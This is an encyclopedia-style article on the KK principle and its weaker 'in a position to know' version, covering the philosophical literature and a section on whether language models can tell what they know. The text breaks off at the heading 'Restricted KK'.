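# Weak KK Principles: Being in a Position to Know That One Knows

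## Knowing, and knowing that one knows

The KK principle is the thesis in epistemology that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. If it is true, a woman who knows that Bamako is the capital of Mali also knows that she knows this. Simple counterexamples have persuaded most philosophers that the principle is too demanding. Its present-day defenders usually hold a weaker version, on which she need only be *in a position* to know that she knows, even if she has not come to know it.

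Researchers have asked a related question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They test whether a model that can answer a question can also tell that it can, and the results depend a good deal on how they ask.

### The principle and its history

The knowledge at issue is knowledge of facts, as opposed to knowing how to swim or knowing a city well. It requires truth, so nobody knows that Timbuktu is the capital of Mali, however sure she feels, because it isn't. On most views it also requires belief. But a true belief can be a lucky guess, which isn't knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires, and much of the argument over KK depends on the answer.

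Logicians write K*p* for "she knows that *p*", where *p* stands for any statement. K*p* is first-order knowledge. KK*p*, "she knows that she knows that *p*", is second-order knowledge. The original principle, here called occurrent KK, is then:

K*p* → KK*p*, for every *p*.

The notation comes from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In 1951 G. H. von Wright proposed treating the logic of "knows" as a branch of modal logic, and in 1962 Jaakko Hintikka worked out one of the first systems of this kind. Modal logicians ask whether everything necessary is necessarily necessary. If "she knows that" replaces "it is necessary that", the question becomes whether KK holds, and Hintikka argued that it does.

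He thought that several eminent philosophers had accepted the principle before him. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, repeat his list: Plato, Aristotle, Augustine, Averroës, Aquinas, Spinoza, Schopenhauer and Prichard. Bernard Williams later added Descartes. Immerman, in *Kumārila and knows-knows*, finds a version of the principle in the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila, following a tenth-century commentator's reading of an obscure passage. On that reading, Kumārila already held the weaker kind of principle, on which a person who gains knowledge by looking is thereby in a position to know that she has gained it, and needs no separate check on her eyesight.

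Hintikka's argument is hard to follow, but David Hemp reconstructs it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*. The reconstruction assumes that knowing *p* requires conclusive evidence for *p*, meaning evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give its owner a reason to stop believing *p*. If someone's evidence left open the possibility that she doesn't know *p*, further inquiry could, in principle, reveal to her that she doesn't know it. That discovery would be a reason to stop believing *p*, because people should not believe what they do not know, so her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence for *p* must therefore rule out the possibility that she doesn't know *p*, which allows her to know that she does.

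This argument concerns a very demanding concept of knowledge, and Hintikka accepted that everyday speakers may use a different one. By 1970 he was presenting KK partly as a symptom of what is wrong with the demanding concept, since evidence that makes further inquiry pointless ends discussion, and he thought philosophers and scientists should want the opposite. Also, even if her evidence allows her to know that she knows, she doesn't have that knowledge until she draws the conclusion. So even if every premise is right, the argument as Hemp gives it shows only that she is in a position to know that she knows.

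Philosophers soon argued both for and against the principle. Segal, in *Knowing That One Knows*, describes an exchange in which Risto Hilpinen defended it from the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief, while David Rynin raised more intuitive objections. Segal sided with Rynin. Even Immerman, who defends a KK principle, concedes that almost every contemporary analytic epistemologist thinks such principles are false.

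### The simple counterexamples

A two-year-old who sees the cat on the couch knows that it is there. But she may well have no concept of knowledge, and without one she cannot think, let alone know, that she knows anything. The same goes for a dog that knows its owner is at the door. Das and Salow mention a purer case, Hector-Neri Castañeda's imaginary character Externus, who has no concept of himself and so cannot have any thought of the form "I know". Hintikka could reply that people use the everyday concept of knowledge when they credit children and dogs with it. This reply protects the principle, but only by excluding most of the knowledge people care about.

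Adults who have all the relevant concepts are also a problem for occurrent KK. Suppose a woman learned at school that Bamako is the capital of Mali, has remembered it ever since, and has never asked herself whether she knows it. If knowledge requires belief, occurrent KK implies that she believes she knows it. Das and Salow find this implausible "on many conceptions of belief", but not necessarily on all. On a more generous conception, belief is a readiness to agree when the question comes up. The woman would agree at once if asked, so on this conception she has believed all along that she knows.

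The counterexamples depend on assumptions that some philosophers resist. Carter (2018) lists them in *Higher order ignorance inside the margins*. Colin Radford, and later Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel, question whether knowledge requires belief. Daniel Greco questions whether someone can know something without believing that she knows it, and Robert Stalnaker questions whether knowledge requires the relevant concepts. Carter still treats the simple form of KK as widely rejected, which is understandable, since its defenders would first have to win an argument about the nature of belief or of concepts.

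The remaining difficulty is that the principle applies to its own results. Substituting K*p* for *p* gives KK*p* → KKK*p*, and the substitution can be repeated without end, adding another K each time. If knowledge requires belief, the woman who knows the capital of Mali must therefore hold infinitely many beliefs, each about the one before. Rynin made a similar complaint, that people readily say someone knows a thing but are usually not prepared to add that she knows that she knows that she knows it.

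Requiring infinitely many pieces of knowledge may not in itself be a problem for KK. Someone who knows that today's temperature is below 20 degrees arguably also knows that it is below 21, below 22 and so on, and nobody objects to that. But this comparison is a weaker defence of KK than it first appears, because the thought that it is below 22 is no harder to think than the thought that it is below 20, while hardly anybody can hold in mind a thought with ten layers of "she knows that".

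### The retreat to "in a position to know"

All of these cases depend on what the knower has so far done or thought. The child has not yet acquired a concept, the woman has not yet asked herself a question, and nobody has considered more than a few levels of knowing that one knows. None of the cases involves a fault in anyone's evidence, memory or eyesight. The woman might have a twin with the same schooling and memory who wondered last week whether she knew the capital of Mali and concluded that she did. The twin would then have second-order knowledge, which the woman, on most views, lacks. Yet the twin seems no better placed, because she has only taken a step that was open to both of them.

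Hence the repair. Write P*q* for "she is in a position to know that *q*". Positional KK is then:

K*p* → PK*p*, for every *p*.

Carter makes only two assumptions about P. The first is that a person can be in a position to know only what is true. The second is that being in a position to know is strictly weaker than knowing, so anyone who knows something is in a position to know it, but someone can be in a position to know something without knowing it. Immerman gives the example of Ann, who has learned that her father has a sister. Ann is in a position to know that she has an aunt, even if she has never considered the question or lacks the word and the concept, because she needs no further facts about her family to find out.

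How much the repair fixes depends on what P means, and accounts differ. The woman who never asked herself the question is the easy case, but the child is harder. Immerman's understanding of P covers the child as well as Ann, whereas Das and Salow count a missing concept as a counterexample even to positional KK, unless its defender restricts the principle to people who have the concepts they need.

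Positional KK avoids the infinite stack of iterated knowledge. If a person knows *p*, the principle implies that she is in a position to know that she knows it (PK*p*). It takes her no further, because it applies only to what she knows, and being in a position to know something is less than knowing it. The principle puts her in a position to know the next level only once she actually knows that she knows *p*.

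Critics of KK have mostly accepted that the weaker principle escapes the simple counterexamples. Immerman points out that Timothy Williamson, KK's best-known opponent, agrees. His main argument concerns the limits on how finely people can tell similar situations apart, and he directs it at the weaker principle too.

### Two senses of "occurrent"

Philosophers of mind often call a thought "occurrent" if someone is having it at the moment. Knowledge is mostly not occurrent. A geographer still knows the capital of Mali when she is asleep, and it would be strange to ask at what minute this morning she was knowing it.

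"Occurrent" has a different sense in "occurrent KK", where it describes second-order knowledge that a person already has, whether or not she is thinking about it. If the principle required her to be consciously thinking that she knows, it would be false, because people still know things while they are asleep.

The choice affects how to describe what happens when someone answers the question "Do you know the capital of Mali?" The twin who settled the matter last week recalls something she already knew. The woman who never considered it may give an answer that sounds exactly the same, but she learns something new about herself, even though she needed no new evidence.

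### Language models, and how researchers question them

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Given "The capital of Mali is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Bamako". Goldstein and Levinstein describe the steps in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, then revises those lists through many layers of calculation, using the earlier words each time. The final list yields the probabilities. The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

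Developers build this ability by showing the model enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal settings, or weights, so that its predictions improve. They usually follow this with fine-tuning, further training that makes useful replies more likely. The weights then hold what the model has learned and stay fixed while it answers questions. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and they change with every text. The difference between weights and activations is loosely like the difference between what a person knows and what is going through her mind.

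A query is the text given to the model, including any instructions, answer choices, and permission to work through the problem before answering. A confidence report is the model's reply when asked how sure it is, either a number ("90%") or a phrase ("probably"). Researchers can also look at the probability the model assigned to its answer. The two measures often disagree. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own thinking, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report that even leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes a similar case in grammar. It compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assigned to the language itself, and found no sign that a model's answers were specially connected to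 its own probabilities.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that gets 70% of a test right and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports are useless for telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call the ability to tell them apart metacognitive sensitivity, which is closer than calibration to knowing what one knows.

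Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a small separate program trained to read some piece of information from the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, with no description of the rules or the board. Although nobody had asked the model about the state of the board, probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers need other experiments to find out whether a model uses such information.

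With these tools, researchers can ask a model first-order questions about the world, such as "What is the capital of Mali?", and second-order questions about the model itself, such as "Do you know the capital of Mali?" In conversation, people often use the second question as a polite way of asking the first, but the two test different things. A model that says yes to every "Do you know...?" question will be right about Mali if it knows the capital, even if it cannot tell what it knows. Researchers therefore need to ask many questions, including some that the model cannot answer. Small changes in wording also matter, since "Do you know that Bamako is the capital of Mali?" gives the answer away.

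Models may even use different mechanisms for the two kinds of question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that the mechanism that detects whether a model knows of a person or thing appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Such a model could answer yes and then fail to produce the fact.

### Whether models know anything

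None of this bears on KK unless models know some things. The discussion of models below assumes that they do, but this is disputed, partly because of the belief requirement on knowledge. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs, and so that they know things as people do, although it allows that their outputs function as claims to knowledge and that people can judge them by that standard. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further. If the thesis in its title is right, a model that outputs "yes" when asked whether it knows the capital of Mali has not asserted anything about Mali or about itself.

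Goldstein and Levinstein are more sympathetic. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether models have beliefs, because beliefs also involve stable dispositions to act. Part of the disagreement is about the word "know". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) examined how several standard definitions of knowledge might apply to a model, and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definition they preferred and whether models can be said to know anything.

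A reader who rejects the assumption can replace "knows" with something less demanding, such as "stores the information and reliably produces it when asked". This substitution barely affects questions about how a model's answers vary with the query. The KK principle might not survive it, since the principle is a thesis about knowledge, and a system could store a fact reliably while storing nothing about its own reliability.

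## What it takes to be in a position to know

Positional KK requires only that second-order knowledge be within the knower's reach, so its strength depends on what counts as within reach. Ernest Sosa used the phrase "in a position to know" in 1974 to explain what makes something evident, and it spread through epistemology after Timothy Williamson relied on it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Philosophers now give several accounts of it and disagree even about ordinary cases.

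Kearl and Willard-Kyle, in *Epistemic cans*, begin with one of these. Albert is sitting at home, awake and of sound mind, while it rains outside. Whether he is in a position to know that it is raining turns out to be hard to say. With a few details filled in and three cases added, Albert can be used to compare the accounts:

- It is raining. Albert can't see the window from his chair, but he could get up and look.
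- He has never learned what the capital of Estonia is. An encyclopedia on his shelf, which he has never opened, gives it as Tallinn.
- He could prove a certain theorem in ten minutes from axioms he knows, but he hasn't tried.
- He isn't thumping the table. If he did thump it, he would know that he was thumping it.

### Accounts that start from a person's evidence

Williamson writes that when someone is in a position to know a fact, it is "open to one's view, unhidden, even if one does not yet see it" (quoted in Heylen, *Being in a position to know and closure*). If she has also done what she is in a position to do to decide the matter, he says, then she knows the fact. He adds that being physically and psychologically capable of knowing it isn't enough, and that no obstacle may block her path to knowing it.

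This doesn't settle Albert's first case. If he is in a position to get up, he passes the test, because he would see the rain if he did. But rain that he can't see from his chair may well count as hidden. Daniel Waxman sees at least a hint of an "austere" reading in the passage, on which the person may only process evidence she already has. The encyclopedia raises the same doubt. The theorem case is easier, since Albert has everything he needs to prove it. He is not in a position to know that he is thumping the table, because he isn't thumping it, and Williamson holds that people can be in a position to know only truths.

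Goldstein and Hawthorne use a more definite account in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*. Roughly, a person is in a position to know something if she would know it if she believed it, with no change in her evidence or reliability. They credit this account to Willard-Kyle's *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, which describes the condition as something like "knowledge minus belief". On this account Albert isn't in a position to know that it is raining, because a belief he formed in his chair would be a guess. Nor is he in a position to know the capital of Estonia. Willard-Kyle uses nearly the same example, and requires that the person need no further inquiry.

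The case of the theorem is less clear. If Albert began to believe it without proving it, he would be guessing again. But Willard-Kyle thinks that a person's position changes mainly when she gets new evidence that she hasn't inferred from the old. A belief that Albert reached by working out the proof should therefore count.

Willard-Kyle also wants to set aside many facts about the person's psychology. His example is a hypochondriac who cannot believe that he is free of flu, although several tests were negative and his doctor has told him he doesn't have it. On this view, the hypochondriac is in a position to know that he is free of flu because someone with the same evidence and a different temperament could know it.

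The counterfactual account has trouble with Williamson's own theory of evidence. On that theory, a person's evidence is everything she knows, so she can't come to know anything while her evidence stays the same. Willard-Kyle replies that the theory is wrong, because a fact can't be evidence for itself. As a fallback, he asks whether the person could move from her present position to one that includes the knowledge. That test may well be right, but it leaves open which moves are allowed, which is what the accounts disagree about.

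Willard-Kyle and Timothy Kearl later criticized the simple counterfactual version using the case of John, a father who cannot bear to think ill of his son. A camera has filmed the son vandalizing school property, and John does everything he can to explain the footage away. If John believed that his son was guilty, he would know it, since he would believe it only if love had stopped blinding him. But as things are, he can't believe it. Kearl and Willard-Kyle accept that John is in a position to know in one sense, but they object that the counterfactual account leaves no room for another sense in which he isn't.

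Heylen reports that Declan Smithies had already distinguished in 2012 between an epistemic position to know, which requires justification good enough for knowledge, and a doxastic position to know, which also requires the ability to base a belief on that justification. The hypochondriac and John are in an epistemic position to know but not a doxastic one. In *Being in a position to know*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) quote a rule of thumb that Smithies later gave for the epistemic kind, that a person is in a position to know something when she would know it if she responded rationally enough to her situation. It is only a rule of thumb because responding would sometimes change the situation.

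A perfectly rational man in Albert's situation would have no more reason than Albert to believe that it is raining or that the capital is Tallinn, but he would know the theorem. He might know it even if the proof were too long for any human to follow, so Albert could be "in a position to know" something that no human could work out.

### Accounts that start from what a person can do

Sven Rosenkranz ties being in a position to know more closely to a person's actual abilities. In *Précis of Justification as Ignorance*, Rosenkranz (2022) places it somewhere between knowing a fact and its merely being feasible to know it. It requires truth, as knowledge does, but not belief. In *Justification as Ignorance* he also requires that the person be physically and psychologically capable of knowing, which would seem to exclude the hypochondriac.

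Rosenkranz's central idea in *On being in a position to know* is that someone in a position to know a fact has an opportunity to come to know it by doing the best she can to decide the question. In *Replies to critics*, Rosenkranz (2022) explains that he writes "the best" rather than "everything" because some ways of investigating a question rule out others, so it may be impossible for her to do everything she is in a position to do.

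Suppose Albert may open only one of two closed boxes and has no reason to prefer either. The left box has something in it, and the right box is empty. He will learn that at least one box isn't empty only if he opens the left one. Rosenkranz denies that Albert is in a position to know this. Opening either box would count as doing his best, so to be in a position to know, he would have to learn it whichever box he opened.

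Elsewhere, Rosenkranz has dropped an earlier requirement that someone in a position to know something must have the opportunity to go on and find it out. His reason is a case in which a gnat sits for a moment on the rim of his glass, in plain view, while he happens to blink. He thinks he was still in a position to know that the gnat was there, although the chance to find out has gone.

Opening a box is a physical act, so getting up from a chair should be allowed too. On Rosenkranz's account, Albert is then in a position to know that it is raining and, provided the encyclopedia is reliable, what the capital of Estonia is. He is in a position to know the theorem because the proof is within his powers, and he would not be if the proof were beyond them.

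Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think "in a position to know" needs no special theory. "In a position to" means roughly "can", so someone in a position to know something can know it. They point out that telling someone she is not in a position to repeat a remark seems to amount to telling her she can't repeat it. In an everyday sense of "can", Albert can know that it is raining, that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia, and that the theorem is true. He can also know that he is thumping the table, since he can thump it and be aware of doing so.

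Whether a person counts as able to do something depends on which facts the speaker takes for granted. Kearl and Willard-Kyle build their account on David Lewis's example of speaking Finnish. Lewis said that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, given the anatomy of each. He also said that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he couldn't speak Finnish. Both remarks were true, because the second also took into account that he had never learned the language. Likewise, a person is in a position to know something, relative to certain facts, if her knowing it is compatible (Kearl and Willard-Kyle say "compossible") with those facts. Albert is in a position to know that it is raining if the speaker allows that he might get up from his chair, but not if the speaker treats his staying there as settled.

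Mona Simion resists this flexibility. She holds that someone who must open her eyes, turn round or go into the next room to find out what is there is not in a position to know it, but only in a position to *come to know* it. Kearl and Willard-Kyle reply that coming to know is one way of knowing. They also doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between thinking and acting. Simion would allow that someone can be in a position to know what complicated evidence supports even if she has to concentrate to see it. It is hard to see why she could not also be in a position to know that there is a jackdaw at the edge of her vision if she has to move her eyes, squint or lean past a lamp post to notice it.

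That is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that the distinction is useless. Kearl and Willard-Kyle agree that Simion may hold a person's present viewpoint fixed for her own purposes. They deny only that this is the one correct way to use the phrase.

The table shows what each account implies about Albert's four cases. The philosophers discuss only some of these cases, so several verdicts come from applying their accounts.

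| Account | Rain | Capital of Estonia | Theorem | Thumping the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhidden fact (Williamson) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably yes | No |
| Counterfactual | No | No | Yes, if he may work out the proof | No |
| Idealized rational response (Smithies) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Opportunity (Rosenkranz) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Can know", in an everyday sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
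| Compossibility | Yes, unless he must stay in his chair | Yes, unless he must leave the book shut | Yes, unless he must do no further reasoning | Yes, unless he must leave the table alone |

The choice of account also affects what to say about the two-year-old who knows that the cat is on the couch but has no concept of knowledge. Rosenkranz holds that someone who lacks the concept isn't in a position to know that she doesn't know something. By the same reasoning, the child isn't in a position to know that she knows where the cat is, so he would agree with Das and Salow that she is a counterexample to an unrestricted positional KK. On the compossibility account, her case is like Lewis's example of speaking Finnish. She can know that she knows, given the kind of mind she has, but not given the concepts she has now.

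### Sam and his professor

For second-order knowledge, the important question is usually about thinking, since people rarely have to go anywhere to find out whether they know something. Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate the issue with Sam, a logic student who is checking whether a very long sentence is a logical truth. His professor wrongly tells him that it is a contradiction, which gives him good evidence that the sentence is false. In fact it is a logical truth, and Sam would prove it if he sat down and tried for ten minutes.

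On what Goldstein and Hawthorne call the conservative reading, Sam isn't in a position to know that the sentence is true. On this reading, he is in a position to know only what he would know if his beliefs changed but nothing else did. His present evidence, including his professor's testimony, stays fixed, and if he believed the sentence while he still had good reason to think it false, he wouldn't know it. On the liberal reading, he is in a position to know it, because further reasoning may change his evidence. Once he has the proof, he no longer has good reason to trust what his professor told him.

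The conservative reading fits the thought that Sam, as things stand, ought to believe his professor. It would be odd to tell him that the truth was available to him all along when his best evidence pointed the other way. The liberal reading fits the equally natural thought that he has everything he needs in order to know. Ordinary speakers could probably say either, and if Kearl and Willard-Kyle are right, each would be true in a suitable conversation.

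A woman may know something while having good evidence that she doesn't know it. She is rather like Sam with respect to her own knowledge, and on the conservative reading she isn't in a position to know that she knows. The liberal reading helps her only if she could reason her way past the misleading evidence. Sam has a proof available, and it isn't obvious that she has anything comparable.

On the liberal reading, as Goldstein and Hawthorne define it, a person's evidence can change only through reasoning. Albert isn't in a position to know about the rain on this reading, because he would have to look.

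### Whether people can be in a position to know falsehoods

In symbols, with ◇ for "it is possible that", most of these philosophers accept two principles:

K*p* → P*p*

P*p* → ◇K*p*

The first principle is familiar from Carter, and Kearl and Willard-Kyle compare it with the principle that people are able to do whatever they actually do. The second principle is that nobody is in a position to know what she couldn't possibly know. Smithies's epistemic sense is an exception if "possibly" means within the person's actual psychological powers, since the hypochondriac is then in a position to know that he is healthy but can't know it.

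A third principle, P*p* → *p*, which Carter also assumes, is more controversial. It says that being in a position to know is *factive*, meaning that it can hold only of truths. Williamson, Willard-Kyle and Rosenkranz treat it as factive. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use the thumping case to argue that in ordinary English it isn't. They argue that each of them is in a position to thump the table knowingly, so each is in a position to know that he is thumping it, even though neither is thumping it.

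This sounds wrong, and Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne try to explain why. Someone who says "John could not have known that we were out of cocktail olives" takes for granted that the olives had run out. Other verbs, such as "realize" and "learn", work the same way. Speakers normally use "can know" only about things they take to be true, and philosophers may have mistaken this habit of speech for a logical requirement.

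Kearl and Willard-Kyle add a case in which the fact depends on what the person believes. A machine will display 1 if the person connected to it believes that it will, and otherwise it will display 0. She knows how the machine works. Before she makes up her mind, she seems able to know that it will display 1, by believing so, and equally able to know that it will display 0, although one of these propositions is false.

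In both cases the person can make the proposition true. Most inquiry doesn't affect what it investigates. For example, looking out of the window to check for rain doesn't make it rain. Rosenkranz says that his account secures factivity only to the extent that trying to decide a question doesn't change the answer. Philosophers can also use "in a position to know" as a technical term that applies only to truths, as Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne allow. The dispute matters less for positional KK, because the principle applies only when a person knows *p*, and then "she knows that *p*" is already true.

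### Why the logic of P is unusual

Logicians call an operator such as "necessarily" *normal* if it obeys two rules. For P, the first rule is that a person is in a position to know every logical truth. The second, closure, is that if she is in a position to know both *p* and that if *p* then *q*, then she is in a position to know *q*. Both rules are appealing because, even if death or distraction stops someone from drawing a conclusion, it seems natural to say that she was in a position to know it.

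In 2016 Heylen showed that closure fails. If closure held, a person who was in a position to know each of two things would be in a position to know both together, since it is easy to see that the two separate truths add up to the joint one. Heylen's counterexample concerns the books in an office. Suppose that their number is even, and that he has never counted them. He knows that he doesn't know whether the number is even, so he is in a position to know that he doesn't know it. He is also in a position to know that the number is even, because he could get up and count. Write *p* for "the number is even", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The argument then runs as follows:

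1. He is in a position to know each: P*p* and P¬K*p*.
2. If closure holds, he is in a position to know both together: P(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
3. So it is possible for him to know both together: ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
4. Anyone who knows both together knows each: ◇(K*p* ∧ K¬K*p*).
5. Knowledge requires truth: ◇(K*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).

According to the last line, he could both know and not know that the number is even, which is impossible. He can find out that the number is even, but once he does, it is no longer true that he doesn't know it.

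A defender of closure who holds evidence fixed might object that counting the books is further inquiry. Rosenkranz's *Being in a Position to Know and Closure* (2016) gives a case that avoids this objection. A bougainvillea in full view has exactly seven blossoms. A storm is about to hit, nobody else is around, and the only person present knows she is too uninterested ever to find out how many there are. She is in a position to know that there are seven, and also in a position to know that nobody will ever know it. But nobody could know both. Rosenkranz, who had defended closure in 2007, offered this case as a concession in his reply to Heylen.

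Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne go further with a proof that doesn't need step 4 and also casts doubt on the first rule. It uses the statement "everything is as it actually is". "Actually" refers to the real world, so the statement is guaranteed to be true, and it follows from the standard logic of "actually". But what it expresses could very easily have been false. If Albert had worn different socks today, things would not have been as they actually are. People in that situation could still have used the same words to express a truth, but it would have been a different truth, about their own world.

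Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne point out that a person who doesn't know the fragile truth couldn't have known it. Suppose Albert doesn't know it. Any world in which he did know it would differ from the actual world in that respect. The fragile truth would then be false in that world, so he couldn't know it there. The same holds for any conjunction of the fragile truth with another claim, such as "everything is as it actually is, and it is raining".

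Suppose that P obeys both rules, and that Albert is in a position to know that it is raining. Since the fragile truth is a logical truth, so is "if it is raining, then everything is as it actually is and it is raining". By the first rule, he is in a position to know this conditional, so by closure he is in a position to know its consequent. It is therefore possible for him to know the consequent, and because he can know it only if things are as they actually are, he must know it already.

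The same argument applies to anything else Albert is in a position to know. If people who know a conjunction know each conjunct, then he already knows everything he is in a position to know. P and K would then apply to exactly the same things, so positional KK would be equivalent to occurrent KK and face the simple counterexamples it was meant to avoid.

The first rule has a false consequence even without closure. If people are in a position to know every logical truth, they are in a position to know each one combined with the fragile truth. By the same reasoning, they already know every logical truth, which nobody does. A critic could reply that truths about what is actual aren't truths of logic. That might save the first rule but not closure, because the counterexamples to closure require only that the fragile truth be true.

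One way out is to give up the link between P and possible knowledge. On this view, being in a position to know something means that one would know it if one were perfectly rational, even if nobody could be, just as scientists reason about frictionless surfaces that may be impossible. Smithies, and David Chalmers in related work, have taken steps toward this view. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne object that many people know that they don't know a particular theorem. Such a person is in a position to know that she doesn't know it and, by the first rule, in a position to know the theorem. If she were perfectly rational, she would then both know the theorem and know that she didn't know it, which is a contradiction even if idealizing to something impossible is acceptable.

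The other option is to keep the link and accept that P isn't normal. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne prefer this, and it seems better. If "in a position to" means "can", we should expect P not to be normal. Albert can stand up and thereby know that he is standing, or stay in his chair and thereby know that he isn't, but he can't know both at once. Rosenkranz also rejects closure in general, partly because human powers of reasoning are limited, though he keeps some simple instances of it.

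Positional KK can produce failures of closure by itself. The principle implies that the woman who has never asked herself whether she knows the capital of Mali is in a position to know that she knows it. She may also be in a position to know that she doesn't yet have this second-order knowledge. But she couldn't know both together, for the same reason that Heylen couldn't know both facts about his books. An argument about KK that combines several things a person is in a position to know therefore has to show that she could know them all at once.

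## Getting from knowing something to knowing that one knows it

If positional KK is true, a person who knows something should have some way of finding out that she knows it. Das and Salow point out that most of the debate about KK ignores how she might do this. If people found out what they know by watching their own behaviour, or by some kind of inner perception, it would be surprising if the method always worked, because there is hardly anything else that people can always learn in these ways. But suppose a woman could work out that she knows the capital of Mali just from the fact that it is Bamako. Then anyone who knew that fact would already have what she needed to work out that she knew it.

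### Answering a question about oneself by thinking about the world

In 1982 Gareth Evans considered how someone would answer the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" He thought she would attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if she had been asked whether there will be a third world war. She would think about governments and armies, not about herself. Conlan, Merlo and Wright, in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, quote his more general claim that people get into a position to say whether they believe something by using whatever procedure they have for deciding whether it is true. Philosophers call this the transparency account of self-knowledge.

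People seem to find out what they know in the same way. Das and Salow imagine someone packing for a holiday who wonders whether she needs her address book to send postcards. She recalls where each of her friends lives and concludes that she knows all the addresses and can leave the book at home. In a simpler example from Gibbons's *Introspecting knowledge* (2018), someone who is asked whether she knows where the keys are says "Yeah" and adds that they're on the dining room table. She may not even notice that the question was about her.

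Byrne (2012), in *Knowing What I See*, notes that Evans's procedure doesn't help a person who has no opinion. If she has no idea whether there is a hawk on the fence post, she can easily know that she doesn't know, but not by thinking about the fence post. This is no problem for positional KK, which concerns only people who do know.

Brie Gertler raised a more serious worry. Someone who thinks over the evidence about a third world war may form a belief she didn't have when the question came up, or lose one she did have. Byrne replies that she can start from the belief she already has, without going back to the evidence, and he has formulated rules for doing so.

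### Byrne's rules

The rule for belief is:

BEL: If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

The rule for knowledge is:

KNOW: If *p*, believe that you know that *p*.

A person *follows* KNOW if she knows that *p* and, because of this, comes to believe that she knows it. If she only believes that *p*, and goes on to believe that she knows it, she is *trying to follow* KNOW. She may not be able to tell which she is doing, but Das and Salow explain that she doesn't need to, just as people follow rules of grammar without knowing that they are following them. If she did need to, she would have to have second-order knowledge before she could use the rule to get it.

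Following KNOW never produces a false belief, because a person can follow the rule only if she knows that *p*, and the belief it produces is that she knows that *p*. Byrne calls such a rule "self-verifying". BEL is safer still, because even trying to follow it requires believing that *p*, which makes the resulting belief true.

Das and Salow compare KNOW with two other rules. One is OR, a simple rule of deduction: if *p*, believe that *p* or *q*. The other is DOORBELL: if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door. A person who follows DOORBELL can know that the bell is ringing and still form a false belief, since faulty wiring sometimes rings it. The table shows whether each rule produces a true belief, given the belief the person starts from.

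| Rule | She knows the premise | Her premise is true, but she doesn't know it | Her premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL | Always true | Always true | Always true |
| OR | Always true | Always true | Sometimes false |
| KNOW | Always true | Always false | Always false |
| DOORBELL | Sometimes false | Sometimes false | Sometimes false |

For someone who starts from knowledge, KNOW is as good as deduction. But if she starts from a true belief that falls short of knowledge, KNOW will lead her to a false belief, while OR will still lead her to a true one. The main objection to using KNOW to defend KK depends on this difference.

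### Why the resulting belief might be knowledge

A rule that leads only to true beliefs may still not lead to knowledge. A hawk's presence on a fence post is hardly evidence that anybody knows it is there, so KNOW looks like a rule for drawing conclusions from bad evidence. Byrne replies that reasoning from bad evidence usually leads to beliefs that are false or true by accident, whereas beliefs formed by following KNOW are true, and not by accident. He admits that this doesn't prove that they are knowledge, but he sees little reason to deny that they are.

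Gibbons thinks that a guarantee of truth is not enough for knowledge. Someone who concludes from the blueness of the sky that arithmetic is incomplete is guaranteed a true belief, since the conclusion is a theorem, but she doesn't learn any mathematics this way. According to Gibbons, a person's knowledge that *p* can itself be her reason for believing that she knows that *p*, so the fact that makes her belief true also justifies it. Gibbons does not count this as an inference, because an inference passes on whatever justification its premises have, whereas a person can know that she believes something even if that belief is unjustified.

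Gibbons argues that knowing that *p* is a reason to believe something about oneself because the questions "Is it true?" and "Do I know it?" are different but connected. Any reason for a person to think that she isn't in a position to know something is also a reason for her to stop believing it. For example, if she learns that half of the apparent barns in the neighbourhood are only painted fronts, the one she is looking at may still be a barn, but she should no longer be sure that it is. A reasonable person therefore answers the two questions together, and she can do so by thinking about barns. Gibbons thinks the step from first-order to second-order knowledge is easy but not guaranteed, and he rejects occurrent KK because of the regress.

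In 2010, Conor McHugh defended a more general conclusion, positional KK for knowers in normal conditions. Philosophers often reject such principles because they accept *reliabilism*, roughly the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person who knows nothing about the process behind her belief may have no way of knowing that the belief is knowledge.

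McHugh argued that a person who knows *p* can know that she knows it without any grounds beyond those she already has for believing *p*, much as she needs no further grounds to know that she believes it. The woman who remembers from school that Bamako is the capital of Mali doesn't also need evidence that her memory is reliable. If McHugh is right, a reliabilist can accept the principle, because the knower doesn't have to investigate the process that produced her belief.

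### Restricted KK

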